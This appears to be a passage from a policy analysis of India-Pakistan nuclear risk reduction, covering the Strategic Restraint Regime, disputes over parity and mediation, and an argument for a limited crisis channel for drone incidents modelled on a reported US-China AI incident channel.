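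India's underlying concern is that limiting its forces to match Pakistan's would leave it weaker against China. Since the 1990s, Pakistan has proposed a Strategic Restraint Regime that would address nuclear restraint, a missile race and risk reduction. India has repeatedly rejected it, citing China as "the primary threat", according to Dawn's *CJCSC Gen Mirza seeks reciprocal steps from India for nuclear risk reduction* (2025). Meegoda proposes including China, with each of the three countries having a national nuclear risk reduction centre like those of the United States and Russia. Experts from the three countries have met unofficially, but Topychkanov found that they tended to avoid discussing nuclear weapons and new technology.

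The argument about China is much stronger against limits on weapons than against a hotline, because India could answer a question about a drone without giving up any missiles. India's conduct at the UN suggests that it sees this difference. That November, the First Committee adopted another Pakistani resolution, on regional confidence-building measures, without a vote, according to Arab News. India could have demanded a vote but apparently did not.

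Pakistan tends to tie risk reduction to parity, a balance between the two countries' forces. In April 2025 General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior military officer, called for reciprocal measures together with "a balance in a wider geostrategic construct". According to Indian Defence News, Khalid Kidwai said in 2026 that Pakistan would not accept a strategic imbalance. Jamil made a narrower offer that year, a joint mechanism for managing crises, but called it a first step towards talks on all disputes, including Kashmir, and also asked for international mediation. India rejects outside mediation, which gives it an easy reason to refuse the whole package, including the crisis mechanism it might want.

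India says it will not resume political talks while Pakistan supports militants, which Pakistan denies doing. *Managing crises in the absence of dialogue*, a February 2026 commentary in the Hindustan Times, calls formal dialogue "politically untenable in India" and argues for mechanisms that can work without trust. India's condition makes sense for talks about Kashmir, since its leaders do not want to reward violence with negotiations. But there is less reason to apply it to a drone channel, because a militant attack is one of the events in which India would most need a quick answer. Indian officials could object that Pakistan would use the channel to deny everything, but they would lose little by testing this if they did not have to delay a response while they waited.

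The United States and China show that rivals can agree on a channel for AI incidents without settling their larger disputes. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit between the two countries' leaders, the American government had announced plans for the channel and a dialogue on AI. India and Pakistan have no comparable political contact, and their missiles would leave far less time for a call. But their operations chiefs speak every week and could add drone incidents to that call without waiting for a summit.
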